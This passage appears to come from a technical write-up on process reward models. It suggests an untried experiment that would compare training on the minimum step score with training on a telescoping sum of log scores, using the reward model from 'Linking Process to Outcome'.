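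The two methods also used different kinds of reward model, so the lead may come from better step scores rather than from how the method combines them. No one seems to have published an experiment comparing training on the minimum with training on a telescoping sum of the same scores. The reward model in *Linking Process to Outcome* would make this test easy, because a developer could train on the lowest value of $1 - h(t)$ instead of the sum of the logarithms.
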